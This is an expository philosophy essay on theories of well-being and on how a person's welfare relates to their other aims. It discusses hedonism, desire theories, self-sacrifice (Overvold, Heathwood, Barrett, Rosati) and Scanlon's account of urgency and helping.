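# Well-being and the other things people care about

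## What well-being is, and what else people care about

Well-being, which philosophers also call welfare, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. It is broader than health or good spirits and covers whatever is ultimately good for that person. People also care about other things, such as their children, their work, a cause or a promise they made years ago, and some pursue these things in ways that leave them poorer, sicker or dead. Doctors, guardians and charities who try to benefit such people have to decide what to do when a person's well-being conflicts with the other things that person cares about. So do the companies that build AI assistants, which are systems that answer, advise or act on behalf of a user.

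Roger Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, defines well-being as what is non-instrumentally or ultimately good for a person. "Non-instrumentally" excludes things that merely lead to a better life. Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, gives the example of a lottery win, which, if it makes your life better, does so through what the money pays for, such as college or holidays. A theory of well-being has to identify the ultimate goods that such things lead to. Well-being can also be negative. Someone who faces nothing but agony may have a life that is worse for them than no life at all.

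The phrase "good for" distinguishes well-being from other kinds of value. Philosophers call this prudential value, meaning the value something has for a particular person. Crisp remarks that the serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it isn't good for the painting.

Health is easily confused with well-being, since clinics that advertise "well-being" sessions usually mean health checks. Health is plausibly part of well-being, but a healthy prisoner may still have a wretched life. Moral goodness is also different from well-being. A gift to a development charity may be morally good, and good for the people it helps, but it is still an open question whether giving it was good for the giver. Heathwood argues that even if philosophers proved that virtue is its own reward, being moral and being well off would still be two different things. Well-being also differs from what makes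 the world better. Some people think that a beautiful thing nobody will ever see makes the world better, though it is good for no one. And when a wicked man prospers, that is good for him, but the world might be better if he did badly.

Crisp illustrates the difference with two painful experiences. Giving blood feels to him like a sacrifice, whereas going to the dentist, which benefits him, feels like weighing present pain against future pain.

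Not everyone accepts the notion of well-being. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that "my own good" makes no sense: a person's pleasure may be good, or it may be good that the person has it, but "for me" adds nothing. Crisp replies that Moore assumes what he needs to prove, that plain "good" is enough for every evaluation. T. M. Scanlon questions whether ethics has much use for the notion.

### Three theories and one contented man

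What well-being consists in is a further question, and philosophers usually sort the answers into three families.

According to hedonists, well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known modern hedonist, measured a pleasure by how long it lasts and how intense it is. Hedonists often prefer the pleasures of the mind to gluttony because they consider mental pleasures more reliable and less likely to cause pain afterwards.

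Desire theorists hold that a person is better off to the extent that their desires are fulfilled. A desire is fulfilled when the desired thing happens, whether or not the person feels satisfied. Many desire theorists count only what people want for its own sake, or what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts.

Objective-list theorists hold that at least some things make a life better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. Their lists often include knowledge, friendship and freedom.

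In *The Standard of Living*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1985) imagined a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill. Religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has taught him to be satisfied with his lot. These theories can lead to very different judgments of his life. A hedonist would say it is going well if his contentment outweighs his fatigue and the pain of his illness. To a desire theorist, it seems to be going well because he wants little more than he has. An objective-list theorist would say it is going badly because he is ill and exploited, however he feels about it.

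The desire theorist can partly answer this case by asking what the man would want if he knew what other lives were like. But as Crisp points out, on this informed-desire view a person benefits only from getting things they actually desire. So the theorist can discount the man's satisfaction with his lot, but can't conclude that he would gain from schooling he has never wished for. Sen took the case as decisive against counting only happiness. He thought happiness valuable, but he found nothing odd in someone still valuing a thing they have learnt to be happy without.

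Hedonism and desire theory have the same implication for the contented man but different implications for a thought experiment by Robert Nozick. He imagined a machine that would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel, without your knowing that you were on it. A hedonist should tell you to plug in. A desire theorist can disagree, because you wanted to actually write the novel, and on the machine you never do. Many philosophers think this refutes hedonism, but Crisp thinks they dismiss it too quickly. A hedonist can accept that people recoil from the machine and say that this attitude is useful, because people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it than people absorbed in something they think worthwhile.

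The other two theories also have awkward cases. In an example from Heathwood, Henry reads in a philosophy book that knowledge is good for people, so he dutifully masters a textbook on insects. It does nothing for him, and he never comes to care about it. It is hard to believe that Henry is better off, and Heathwood thinks a critic can construct a similar case for anything on an objective list, because someone could always have the thing and be unmoved by it.

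Desire theories of well-being have trouble with desires about things outside one's own life. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with what seems to be a fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and years later the stranger recovers without Parfit knowing. On the simplest desire theory, the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which he found implausible. Some theorists respond by counting only desires about one's own life, but then a fan gains nothing when the team she supports from a distance wins, which also seems wrong. If all desires count, it is also hard to explain how anyone could knowingly sacrifice themselves, since they would be doing what they most want.

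No theory of well-being is generally accepted. People can often help others without one because, as Heathwood observes, some acts harm people and others benefit them on every theory. An untreated toothache, for example, is bad for a person whichever theory is right. The choice of theory matters most when a person's feelings, wishes and circumstances suggest different answers about what is good for them.

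### Butler on the claim that everyone is selfish

According to an old argument, people care only about their own good. Whatever they do on purpose, they do because they want something, and they are pleased when they get it, so their own satisfaction must be what they were after. On this view, a father who sits up all night with a sick child is as selfish as a miser, and the two differ only in what satisfies them.

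In *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), Joseph Butler distinguished two kinds of desire. Everyone, he held, has a general desire for their own happiness, which he called self-love, and it seeks external things only as a means to that happiness. People also have "particular affections", such as hunger, ambition, the wish for revenge and love of a friend, each with its own external object. A hungry man wants food, and a vengeful man wants his enemy hurt and may want this whether or not it will do him any good.

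Butler granted that every affection belongs to the person who has it, and that the pleasure of satisfying it is that person's own. But if this were enough to make an affection self-love, everything anyone does would come from self-love, simply because of how we used the word. We would still need other words to distinguish a man who coolly works out what will be to his advantage from one who, out of friendship or hatred, "runs upon certain ruin". The argument for universal selfishness depends on confusing who has a desire with what the desire is for.

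He added that eating food pleases us more than swallowing a stone would because we have an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure depends on a prior desire for the food, so it can't be what we originally wanted. This argument doesn't work for every pleasure. The smell of bread can please someone who had no appetite for it a moment before, and a determined opponent might say that hunger is just a desire for the pleasure of eating. Cases where people ruin themselves are much harder to redescribe as the pursuit of pleasure. Someone who wrecks his life to destroy an enemy has chosen very badly if he wanted pleasure, and he may well know it.

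Butler also concluded, though people who quote him sometimes leave this out, that benevolence is no more opposed to self-love than ambition is, since both aim at something other than one's own happiness. If benevolence is disinterested, so are hatred and the love of reputation. A person whose only desire was self-love could not be happy, because happiness comes from getting what particular affections seek. Butler thought that a man who labours for honour and one who labours as hard for the public good would enjoy success equally, but that if they failed, the benevolent man would be better off, because he would at least know he had tried to do good. So Butler's argument establishes that people want things other than their own good, but whether wanting them makes a person worse off depends on the facts of each life.

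### Sympathy and commitment

Two and a half centuries later, Sen (1977) found the selfishness argument still in use in economics. *Rational Fools* begins with F. Y. Edgeworth, who in 1881 made self-interest the first principle of the subject while believing that actual people were only "impure" egoists. Later economists did not need to assume even that much, because they defined their terms so that anyone who chooses consistently pursues their own interests. If you choose x when you could have had y, you have "revealed" a preference for x, and your utility is a number that is higher for whatever you prefer. So as long as your choices are consistent, you maximise your own utility. Sen pointed out that this is equally true of an egoist, a "raving altruist" and a class-conscious militant. He credited Butler with arguing against the same move in 1726.

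Suppose three people each send a hundred pounds to a campaign against torture. The first loses sleep thinking about the victims. The second sleeps well but thinks torture is wrong. The third wants to impress an employer who supports the campaign. An economist who has only their bank records will conclude that all three prefer giving the money to keeping it. That is true in the economist's sense of "prefer", but it leaves out their different motives.

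Sen called the first two motives sympathy and commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), an essay on the paper, reproduces the passage in which he illustrates them with torture. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, that is sympathy, because their suffering lowers your own welfare. If the knowledge doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. Sen called action from sympathy egoistic in one important sense, because relieving the other person's pain also relieves your own. Commitment, he wrote, "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare", and much of traditional economics treats the two as identical.

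Observing more choices doesn't necessarily help. Cudd's *Commitment as Motivation* recounts another of Sen's examples, in which people take turns choosing from a basket of apples and mangoes. A guest who likes mangoes better will take one when there are plenty, but will take an apple when only one mango remains, so as not to deprive the next person. Taken alone, these choices imply that the guest prefers mangoes to apples and also apples to mangoes. Anyone who knows about manners can see that the choices are reasonable.

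Cudd also sets out three assumptions that Sen found packed together in the word "self-interest":

- that a person's welfare depends only on what they themselves consume;
- that a person's goal is always to maximise their own welfare;
- that a person always chooses so as to advance their own goals, whatever those are.

Sympathy is enough to refute the assumption about consumption, which economists can easily give up. Commitment casts doubt on the assumption that people always aim at their own welfare. Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, also questioned the assumption about goals. He argued that someone who lives among others can have reason to follow rules that don't serve their own goals, even when those goals are unselfish.

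An economist can object that people may keep promises for a hidden benefit, such as a reputation for reliability. Cudd answers that keeping a promise doesn't feel like that, and that once economists include mental states in their explanations, they have no theoretical reason to insist that every motive is self-regarding. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks there must be a hidden benefit, but it doesn't rule out that a particular person keeps a promise to protect a reputation. Sen left open how much commitment influences behaviour, and thought that finding out would take introspection and discussion as well as evidence of what people choose.

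Sympathy and commitment can also be hard to tell apart. A committed opponent of torture may expect to feel better after protesting, which makes the protest look like sympathy too. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that sympathy and commitment differ in the reason a person acts on, regardless of the gain in welfare they expect. He adds that even someone who acts from sympathy need not be trying to improve their own welfare. This reading brings Sen closer to Butler, who would have said that a person moved by pity wants the suffering to stop and that their own relief comes with it.

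Commitments aren't always admirable. Loyalty to a group can lead people to give up their own interests for a bad cause, and Cudd notes that oppressed people sometimes do this after coming to believe that they deserve second-class treatment. The contented man with the hard life could be one of them. Still, Sen held that anyone concerned with how policies affect people has to consider both their well-being and their agency, which is the capacity to form their own aims and values and to act on them, sometimes at the expense of their well-being.

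Suppose a prison officer discovers that her colleagues are torturing inmates. She sleeps well enough, but she thinks the torture is wrong and plans to report it, knowing that she will probably lose her job and most of her friends. She asks someone she trusts for help. If he wants to promote her well-being, he may try to talk her out of it, unless he thinks that acting rightly is itself part of her good. If he wants to advance her aims, he will help her write the report. Or he might leave the decision to her and look after her interests, meaning things that would help her achieve most aims she might have, such as a lawyer, some savings and another job to go to. He could sincerely describe any of these as benefiting her. So when someone says "benefit this person", do they mean the person's well-being, their aims, or something else?

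## A parent who dies for the children: self-sacrifice and desire theories

On the simplest desire theory, getting what they most want is always best for people, so anyone who helps the prison officer report her colleagues benefits her, whatever happens to her job and her friendships. Sen complained that economists assume something like this when they treat choices as a measure of welfare, and designers of machine learning systems can make the same assumption about users. Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, argued that such a theory implies that self-sacrifice is impossible.

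His example is a father who wants more than anything else for his four sons to go to an expensive private college. The father isn't rich, and his only valuable possession is a large life insurance policy. After thinking carefully, he ends his life so that the insurance will pay for college. All four sons finish their education and go on to lead happy lives. In the example, the father is thinking clearly and his sons thrive without him, though nobody could count on either in real life. Given these assumptions, it seems obvious that he gave up his own good for theirs.

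### How the contradiction arises

On Overvold's account, an act is self-sacrifice only if it meets three conditions:

- the person expects to lose well-being by it, and does;
- the act is voluntary;
- the person could have done something else that, as they correctly believe, would have been better for them.

He thought the loss should be great, since people reserve the word for serious losses, but his argument doesn't need this.

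The theory he attacked was Richard Brandt's version of the informed-desire view, on which the best option for a person is the one they would most want with all the relevant information vividly in mind. This allows for mistakes, such as buying a house without knowing that it has dry rot, but the father makes no mistake of this kind:

1. He acts voluntarily, so of the options open to him, dying is the one he most wants.
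2. He has all the relevant facts clearly in mind, so dying is also the option he would most want with full information.
3. According to the theory, whatever a person would most want with full information is best for that person.
4. So dying is best for him, and no other option would have been better.
5. Self-sacrifice requires that another option would have been better. So the father has not sacrificed himself.

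The same argument applies to anyone who gives something up. If they act under compulsion, or without knowing what they will lose, they may suffer a loss, but it isn't self-sacrifice. If they act freely and knowingly, the theory implies that they lose nothing. Butler answered the selfishness argument by showing that a person can want something other than their own good, but his reply doesn't help here. Even if the father wants only his sons' happiness, the theory implies that he benefits when that desire comes true.

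A critic could reject the first step, since people sometimes act from duty without wanting to. Overvold replied that he used "want" broadly enough to cover any motive, including the wish to do one's duty. A desire theorist could instead claim that moral beliefs move people to act without any desire, so that a dutiful person fulfils no desire by doing their duty. This would make sacrifice possible, but only for people who act from moral belief. Mariqueo-Russell (2023) points out in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* that someone might give up their life to save a loved one while believing that the loved one will go on to do great harm. This person acts against their moral beliefs, so desire must move them, yet the act still looks like a sacrifice. The father also seems to act from love.

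Many philosophers accepted the argument. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, lists Brandt himself, James Griffin, L. W. Sumner and Stephen Darwall among them. Darwall went on to define a person's welfare in terms of what we should want for them if we care about them.

### Adding up a whole life

Heathwood thinks that these philosophers refuted only one version of the desire theory. A theorist could rank the lives open to someone by describing them and asking which one the person prefers now. Or she could go through each life from beginning to end, add up the desires that are fulfilled and subtract the ones that aren't, giving more weight to the intense ones. Overvold's argument assumes the first method, but Heathwood recommends the second.

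The two methods can give different answers even when nobody else is involved. Suppose you want to go cycling and don't know that it is about to rain. Cycling comes out best if we ask you now, but staying at home comes out best if we add up, because once you are soaked you will very much want to be somewhere else. Heathwood also has a reason for adding up that doesn't involve sacrifice. People's preferences about their lives change as they get older, so if their preferences at the time decided how good a life was, the same life could be good overall at one time and bad overall at another. He thinks this makes as little sense as a life having different total lengths at different times.

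Invented figures show how adding up fulfilled desires over a lifetime allows the father's death to be a sacrifice. Suppose his life up to the day of his decision contains 40 units of fulfilled desire, net of frustrated ones. If he lives, he will never be able to pay for college and will sometimes feel guilty about it, but he will get over the guilt and have decades of other things he wants, for a lifetime total of 100. If he dies, fulfilling his strongest present desire, the one about college, adds 30 units to the 40 he already has. His total is then 70, which is 30 less than if he had lived.

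He still chooses to die, because most of the fulfilment he would get from a longer life would come from desires he doesn't have yet. When he decides, he wants his sons to be educated more than he wants anything for his own later years. His choice meets all of Overvold's conditions, since he does what he most wants, knows what he will lose, and ends up 30 units worse off.

An opponent might doubt that the father could prefer one life while vividly understanding that the other contains far more of what he will want. Heathwood answers that people do this all the time. Someone can know that they will be very glad to have seen the dentist and still not want to go. This might just be weakness of will, so he adds a case in which the person is not weak. An evil genius offers a good Samaritan two futures. In one, she lives in luxury and enjoys it while everyone else is miserable. In the other, she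 toils and hates it while everyone else flourishes. In either future, she will no longer care how other people are doing. She can see that luxury would fulfil far more of her desires, but she chooses toil because she is a good Samaritan.

I think this fully answers the claim that desire theories make self-sacrifice impossible. But Heathwood's theory may still imply that some real sacrifices are not sacrifices.

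### When the wish is strong enough

Suppose the father's wish for his sons is worth 70 units instead of 30, with everything else the same. Then dying gives him 110 and living gives him 100, so adding up implies that dying was best for him and that he sacrificed nothing. At 60 units he would have broken even. So the more he wants his sons to do well, the less he gives up by dying for them, until he gives up nothing.

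A desire theorist might object to the figures because the father dies four years before his eldest son starts college, so he isn't alive when his wish comes true. Some theorists hold that a fulfilled desire benefits a person only if they still have the desire when it comes true. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, leans towards this view, though he notes that opinions about it vary widely. On this view the father gets only 40 units by dying, however much he loves his sons, so dying always makes him worse off. Heathwood, however, includes the sons' education among the satisfactions in the shorter life when he discusses the case.

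But the problem comes back if the father survives. Suppose he can pay for college only by taking work that ruins his health. He spends the rest of his life in pain, and his fulfilled desires in those years only just balance his frustrated ones, apart from his great wish, which is fulfilled when he sees all four sons graduate. He has the 40 units from before, nothing on balance from the other desires of his later years, and 70 for his sons. That makes 110, against the 100 he would have had in good health, so adding up implies that he is better off for having taken the work. He might well say that it was worth it, but he could mean that his sons' lives matter more to him than his own comfort, not that it was better for him.

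Heathwood considers this kind of objection in a gentler case. Alice badly wants to go dancing with her friends on Friday night, but she spends the evening at a soup kitchen because she thinks it is right. Nobody makes her stay, so a critic can argue that she wants to be there more than anywhere else all evening. If so, she gets more of what she wants than she would have at the disco, and the theory implies that she gave up nothing.

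Heathwood replies that this doesn't follow. How good the disco would have been for Alice depends on the desires she would have had there, and she doesn't have many of these while she is serving soup, such as the desire to hear a particular song or dance with a particular person. Even if her wish to be at the soup kitchen has a strength of 10 and her wish to be dancing has a strength of 8, the desires satisfied at the disco might have added up to 15. To revive the objection, the critic has to stipulate that Alice would have spent the evening at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen and hardly caring about the dancing. In that case, Heathwood says, it is no longer intuitive that dancing would have been better for her.

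This is persuasive about Alice, because once the critic has filled in the details, there is nothing left at the disco for her to miss. But the father would have got over his guilt and had a long, healthy life full of things he wanted. That life comes out worse for him only because one very strong desire outweighs everything in it. Heathwood calls the judgment that the original father acted against his own good "very clear and strong", and thinks no desire theorist could plausibly reject it. With the wish at 70 units, his theory requires him to reject it. Heathwood could reply that a man with such an intense wish would never get over its failure, which would make the longer life less valuable. That may be true of many parents, but nothing in the theory guarantees it.

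Mariqueo-Russell objects instead that Heathwood's 2011 account always places the loss from a sacrifice in the future or in a life not lived, whereas some sacrifices feel like losses at the time. People who spend a sunny day handing out leaflets about air pollution, when they would much rather be in the park, seem to be frustrating stronger desires than they are fulfilling. Mariqueo-Russell concludes that they are, and that desires do not always move people in proportion to their strength. As evidence, he cites a severely depressed man who longed to be at his son's wedding and had medical treatment in the hope of getting there, but could not get out of bed on the day. If a strong desire can fail to move someone, a weaker one can move them more than its strength would suggest.

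If this is right, nobody can infer that the father's wish had a strength of 70 just because he acted on it. Perhaps its strength was 30 and it motivated him more than that strength would suggest. But this can't help with a father whose wish really does have a strength of 70. It also makes choices worse evidence of what is good for people, since someone watching the leafleter couldn't tell from her behaviour that she would have been better off in the park.

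### Desires that reach beyond one's own life

Another approach is to leave some desires out of the sum. Perhaps the father's 70 units shouldn't count toward his own well-being, because they come from a wish on his sons' behalf.

Philosophers call the general difficulty the scope problem. In Griffin's words, "one's desires spread themselves so widely over the world" that many of their objects have nothing to do with the person's own well-being. The standard example is Parfit's stranger, whose recovery Parfit hopes for but never hears about. Barrett points out that even if Parfit had kept hoping for all those years and was then told of the recovery, it is hard to believe that the recovery itself would make his life go better.

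Overvold's solution was to count only desires for things that could not happen unless the person existed at the time. The father's sons can go to college whether he exists or not, so his desire that they go does not count, however strong it is. By dying, he gains 40 units and loses 60. Parfit's Success Theory has a similar limit, counting only desires about one's own life. Both limits give the right answer about the stranger.

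Such a limit leaves out too much, as the case of the sports fan shows. Heathwood thinks that people's hopes for their children are just as hard to exclude. If a mother's dearest wish is for her daughter to be happy, and the daughter is, it is strange to say that this part of the mother's life has not gone well.

Overvold's limit also counts too many desires as relevant to well-being. The philosopher Robert Adams noticed that people sometimes knowingly do what is worse for themselves for the sake of an ideal rather than for anyone else's benefit. In one example, quoted in Heathwood's *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), love of truthfulness leads someone to tell the truth though it does her great harm and helps nobody. Adams called such desires idealistic. The truth-teller wants not to lie, and she can't fulfil this desire unless she exists. So the desire passes Overvold's test,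 and if it is strong enough, the theory implies that telling the truth made her better off, even though it ruined her.

Even desires about other people can pass the test if they are reworded. If I want you to learn to ride a bicycle, my desire is about you, but if I want to help you learn, it is partly about me. Mariqueo-Russell uses this example to show how hard it is to separate desires about oneself from desires about others. I might buy you the bicycle at considerable expense in either case, and it would be odd if the wording of my desire decided whether I had made a sacrifice.

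### Wanting and being drawn to something

Heathwood's later proposal looks at how a person wants something and puts no limit on what they want. He distinguishes two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, you want whatever you are disposed to try to bring about, so if you do something voluntarily, you must have wanted to do it. In the attraction sense, you want something only if it genuinely attracts you. He borrows an example from Justin Gosling, who longs to go for a walk but gets a note from a friend in the blackest of moods and goes to see him "with a sinking heart". Gosling wanted most of all to visit his friend in the behavioural sense, but in the attraction sense he didn't want to at all. Heathwood holds that only desires in the attraction sense matter to well-being.

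This helps with cases where adding up a whole life does not. Suppose you and a friend both badly want the last slice of pizza, and you say you are full and let your friend have it. You never regret it. Eating the slice would have made no difference to the rest of your life, so there are no future desires to weigh against your generosity. You got what you wanted in the behavioural sense, but the pizza attracted you more than your friend's enjoyment did. If the pizza attracted you with a strength of 10, and the thought of your friend enjoying it with a strength of 3, then you gave up 7.

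The distinction also explains cases that have nothing to do with generosity, which is a good sign that Heathwood didn't invent it just to answer Overvold. Suppose a smoker quits and craves cigarettes for a month. At every moment he does what he most wants in the behavioural sense, which is not to smoke. Then he dies of an unrelated aneurysm, so quitting never benefits his health. He surely had a bad month, and the attraction theory can explain why, since he went without the cigarettes that attracted him.

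Heathwood accepts that generosity is sometimes in a person's own interest. If you would have loved to see your friend eat the slice, and would have felt guilty eating it yourself, then letting your friend have it may be the best thing for you. This is plausible for pizza, but much less so when someone gives up their life. Mariqueo-Russell describes a parent who sacrifices themselves to save their children from terrible harm and finds, when they consider the alternative, that they are enthusiastic about doing it. Overvold's father wants college for his sons more than anything else in the world, and it would be surprising if the prospect didn't attract him. If it does, the 70 units remain in the sum. Two fathers could then do the same thing for their sons, and it would be a sacrifice only for the one who was reluctant.

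Mariqueo-Russell also worries about people who still pursue their aims although depression has left them with little enthusiasm for anything. If only attraction matters, whether they succeed makes no difference to their well-being. Heathwood accepts a similar conclusion about a being who plays chess as a computer does, trying to win but not minding if it loses. Someone in a mild depression who finishes the book she has worked on for years isn't much like this being, especially if the project used to excite her.

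### For whose sake

Barrett's solution is that something is good for you to the extent that you want it for your own sake. He thinks philosophers have overlooked part of the structure of desire. They usually describe a desire by who has it, what it is for and how strong it is. Barrett adds the person for whose sake one has it, which he calls the desire's target. Imagine a woman who is up for a prestigious award and accuses her father of wanting her to win for his own sake and not for hers. She may be wrong about him, but her accusation makes sense. In either case the same person would want the same thing just as strongly, so the usual description can't capture the difference.

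Overvold's father presumably wants college for his sons' sake. So the desire doesn't count toward his well-being, however strong it is and however much the prospect excites him, and he gives up 60 units by dying. Unlike the limit to desires about one's own life, this limit still lets parents gain when their children do well, because people often want things for several reasons at once. Perhaps 60 of the father's 70 units are for his sons' sake and 10 are for his own. Then dying gives him 50 units, 50 fewer than living would. In Barrett's example, a parent begs a child to wear a helmet "for me". That parent will be worse off if the child gets hurt, whereas Parfit normally won't be worse off if the stranger dies.

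Barrett's explanation of a person's good would be circular if wanting something for your sake just meant wanting it because it is good for you, but he denies that it means this. A mother can tell her grown-up son that he is very well off living a life of debauchery and villainy, but that she wants him to be a better person for his own sake, even if it makes him worse off. Her remark makes sense, so wanting something for someone's sake must be different from wanting it because it would increase their well-being. Barrett takes wanting something for someone's sake to be a basic psychological fact that needs no further definition.

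I find this a convincing reply to the charge of circularity, but other difficulties remain. Someone could want, purely for their own sake, a complete stranger to recover, and on Barrett's account they would benefit if the stranger did. Barrett answers that the benefit becomes believable if we fill in the story, perhaps by supposing that they felt a deep kinship with the stranger. If we can't, the desire is as pointless as a desire to count blades of grass, and desire theorists already need some way to deal with such desires. Adams's truth-teller is a harder case. If she tells the truth because she wants, for her own sake, to be an honest person, then Barrett accepts that honesty benefits her, and that the benefit could outweigh everything she lost if the wish is strong enough. He finds this plausible and compares being morally upright with achieving any other personal project, but someone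 who thinks she plainly ruined herself won't agree.

The account may also be hard to apply. A parent who has built their life around their children may not know how much of what they want for the children is for the parent's own sake, and a friend trying to work out what would be good for the parent will know even less.

### Sacrifice without a net loss

All of these repairs keep Overvold's assumption that a person who sacrifices themselves must end up worse off than they could have been. Connie Rosati rejected it in 2009. As Mariqueo-Russell explains in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being* (2023), Rosati thinks that sacrificing yourself means losing part of your self, which includes your body, your psychological integrity, and some of your projects and relationships. Such a loss usually lowers a person's well-being, but it doesn't have to. So on her view, the father sacrificed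 himself even if dying gave him 110 units and living would have given him 100.

One of Darwall's examples illustrates Rosati's account. Sheila has a disease that will destroy her memory. A cheap medicine would cure it, but she prefers to give the money towards rebuilding a city after a war. For Rosati, this is a sacrifice because Sheila is giving up her mind, and we don't need to compare the strength of her wish for the city with the strength of everything else she will ever want.

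Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a theory of the self. He imagines a dissident who cares above all about democratic reform and protests publicly, knowing that she will spend years in prison for it. She may care so much about reform, and so little about anything else, that protesting is the best thing for her. Raibley thinks we could still call it a sacrifice, because she loses basic goods such as her health, her happiness and the company of other people. Similarly, an act that maims someone harms them even if every alternative would have been worse.

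Mariqueo-Russell gives two counterexamples to Rosati. A person who gives all their savings to charity might keep their health, relationships and projects, and lose only the comforts the money would have bought. This seems to be a sacrifice, though they have lost no part of themselves. And a person who donates a kidney to a stranger, expecting nothing, might then learn that the stranger is a billionaire who will make them rich. Mariqueo-Russell doesn't think this donor has sacrificed themselves. I'm less sure, since one could equally say that the donor made a sacrifice and then got lucky. The savings example is stronger, because the loss of well-being is what makes it look like a sacrifice.

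Even if Rosati is right about what "self-sacrifice" means, desire theorists still have to explain how someone can knowingly choose what is worse for them. The dissident's friend can agree that she will be sacrificing herself if she protests, but to know whether talking her out of it would do her any good, he needs to know whether her life would go better if she stayed at home.

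## A man who goes hungry to build a monument: should helpers promote well-being?

The dissident's friend wanted to know whether her life would go better if she stayed at home, but a stranger deciding whether to help someone may need to know something else. In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) imagined a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Other people could help him get enough to eat or build the monument, and the burden on them would be the same. Scanlon thought the man has a stronger claim to help with food, although he would rather have the monument.

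### Wanting something badly and having a claim to it

A claim here is something a person can demand of strangers. As Porter (2024) explains in *Enacted appreciation and the meta-normative structure of urgency*, Scanlon called an interest "urgent" when it affects how much support other people owe us. Scanlon allowed that the man may have some claim to help with a project that matters so much to him, but thought this claim was weaker than the claim to food, and would be even if the man cared about both equally.

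Suppose a village fund can buy the man either a winter's food or a load of stone, and he asks for the stone. Two assumptions would commit the villagers to buying it:

1. The more a person wants something, the more they benefit from getting it.
2. The more a person would benefit from something, the stronger their claim to it.

The first assumption is roughly what desire theorists believe, and the second sounds like ordinary fairness. If food comes first, at least one of them is false. In 1975 Scanlon argued that "subjective" standards for comparing people's gains and losses, which depend only on their preferences, give the wrong answers about which claims are urgent. But *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, Darwall's review of Scanlon's essays, reports that Scanlon later decided that explaining well-being and explaining which interests carry moral weight were less closely related than he had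 supposed. This casts doubt on the second assumption too. Perhaps the monument would do the man more good than anything else in his life, but strangers still owe him only food.

One of Scanlon's complaints about subjective standards was that they leave people open to being "held up" by anyone with expensive tastes. A villager who is miserable without imported wine could take money from the hungry if he were miserable enough. Scanlon considered the reply that people can control their tastes and should therefore pay for them, but he thought the history of a taste is irrelevant to the strength of a claim. On this view, a man whose parents raised him to build the monument has no more claim to stone than a man who took up the project last spring.

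Scanlon admitted that the reasons for preferring an objective standard seemed inconclusive and possibly circular. It would be circular, for example, to say that food is urgent because other people owe it to the hungry, and that they owe it because it is urgent.

Bruenig (2013), in *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*, objects to using the case as an argument against giving poor people cash. He thinks a cash transfer is the recipient's income, just like a wage, and that if spending income on monuments is bad, the state should ban it for rich and poor alike. This is a good objection to anyone who wants to control how the man spends his money, but Scanlon's claim was about what other people must give him. The villagers could owe him the price of a winter's food, pay it in cash and let him spend it on stone. It is harder to say whether they would then owe him the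 food a second time.

### Three jobs for one idea

In a lecture called *The Status of Well-Being*, Scanlon (1996) asked what the idea of well-being is useful for. He thought people commonly expect it to do three jobs:

- to guide a person's own decisions, at least when nobody else is affected;
- to identify what a friend, parent or other benefactor has reason to promote;
- to represent a person's interests in moral argument.

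People usually treat well-being's role in a person's own decisions as the basic one. They think my well-being matters to my friends and to morality because it matters to me. Scanlon argued that well-being plays very little role in a person's own decisions.

Someone who listens to music may say they do it because they enjoy it. If you ask why that is a reason, they could reply that enjoyment makes a life better, which would be true but strange. The man with the monument would find it at least as strange to be told that finishing it would improve his life, because he is building it for his god. Scanlon called well-being an "inclusive good". It consists of other things, such as enjoyment, friendship and success in worthwhile aims, which are good in their own right rather than because they add to a person's well-being.

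He also thought that people deciding how to live rarely need to know where their own well-being ends. Someone who loves her family feels their losses as her own, and she can help them without working out how much she gains by it. One might object that the boundary matters because a loss of well-being now can be fully made up for by more well-being later, whereas a loss for someone else's sake can't. Scanlon replied that giving up comfort for your own future health feels just as much like a sacrifice as giving it up for a friend. Crisp's remark about the dentist suggests that not everyone feels this way, so the appeal to feeling doesn't settle much.

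Well-being gives limited guidance even in large decisions, such as choosing a career. Success in your main aims is a large part of your well-being, and when you choose a career you are still deciding what those aims will be. Until you have chosen, there is no definite answer to what would make you succeed. Scanlon gives the example of Ivan Ilych, the dying official in Tolstoy's story. Ivan is bothered not by a general lack of accomplishment but by having devoted his life to things that now seem unimportant to him and neglected others that would have been worthwhile.

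A critic could say that other aims are optional, but it is irrational not to care about your own well-being. Scanlon answers that people who don't floss are irrational because they think they have a reason to floss and don't act on it. Ignoring any other reason you accept would be irrational in the same way. Someone who sees no reason at all to care about their future may be making a serious mistake, but a mistake about reasons isn't always a failure of rationality.

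Scanlon concluded that well-being is not a "master value", a single good that makes everything else worth having. Research in pure mathematics may improve a mathematician's life, but it is worth doing because it is a serious attempt to understand deep questions. He did accept that most valuable things contribute to somebody's well-being, because people's lives go better when they successfully pursue what is worthwhile.

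On Scanlon's account, unlike on a simple desire theory, success benefits the man only if the monument is worth building. A friend who believes in the same god will probably think it is. An atheist friend might think it is a waste, or might value it as a work of art or an expression of gratitude. She has to decide whether the monument is worth building in order to decide whether it would be good for him.

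Scanlon's account of the moral job also suggests a non-circular reason for putting food first. People choosing rules for a whole society don't know what each member will care about, so they can't work out in advance what would be best for each one. But they can provide things that people have reason to want whatever their aims are, such as Rawls's "primary goods", which include income, liberties and the social conditions for self-respect. Food clearly belongs with these, whereas the case for the monument depends on an aim that the man has adopted and is responsible for. Scanlon admitted that dividing responsibility in this way is itself a moral choice, but he thought this was harmless as long as an argument for a principle doesn't assume the same principle.

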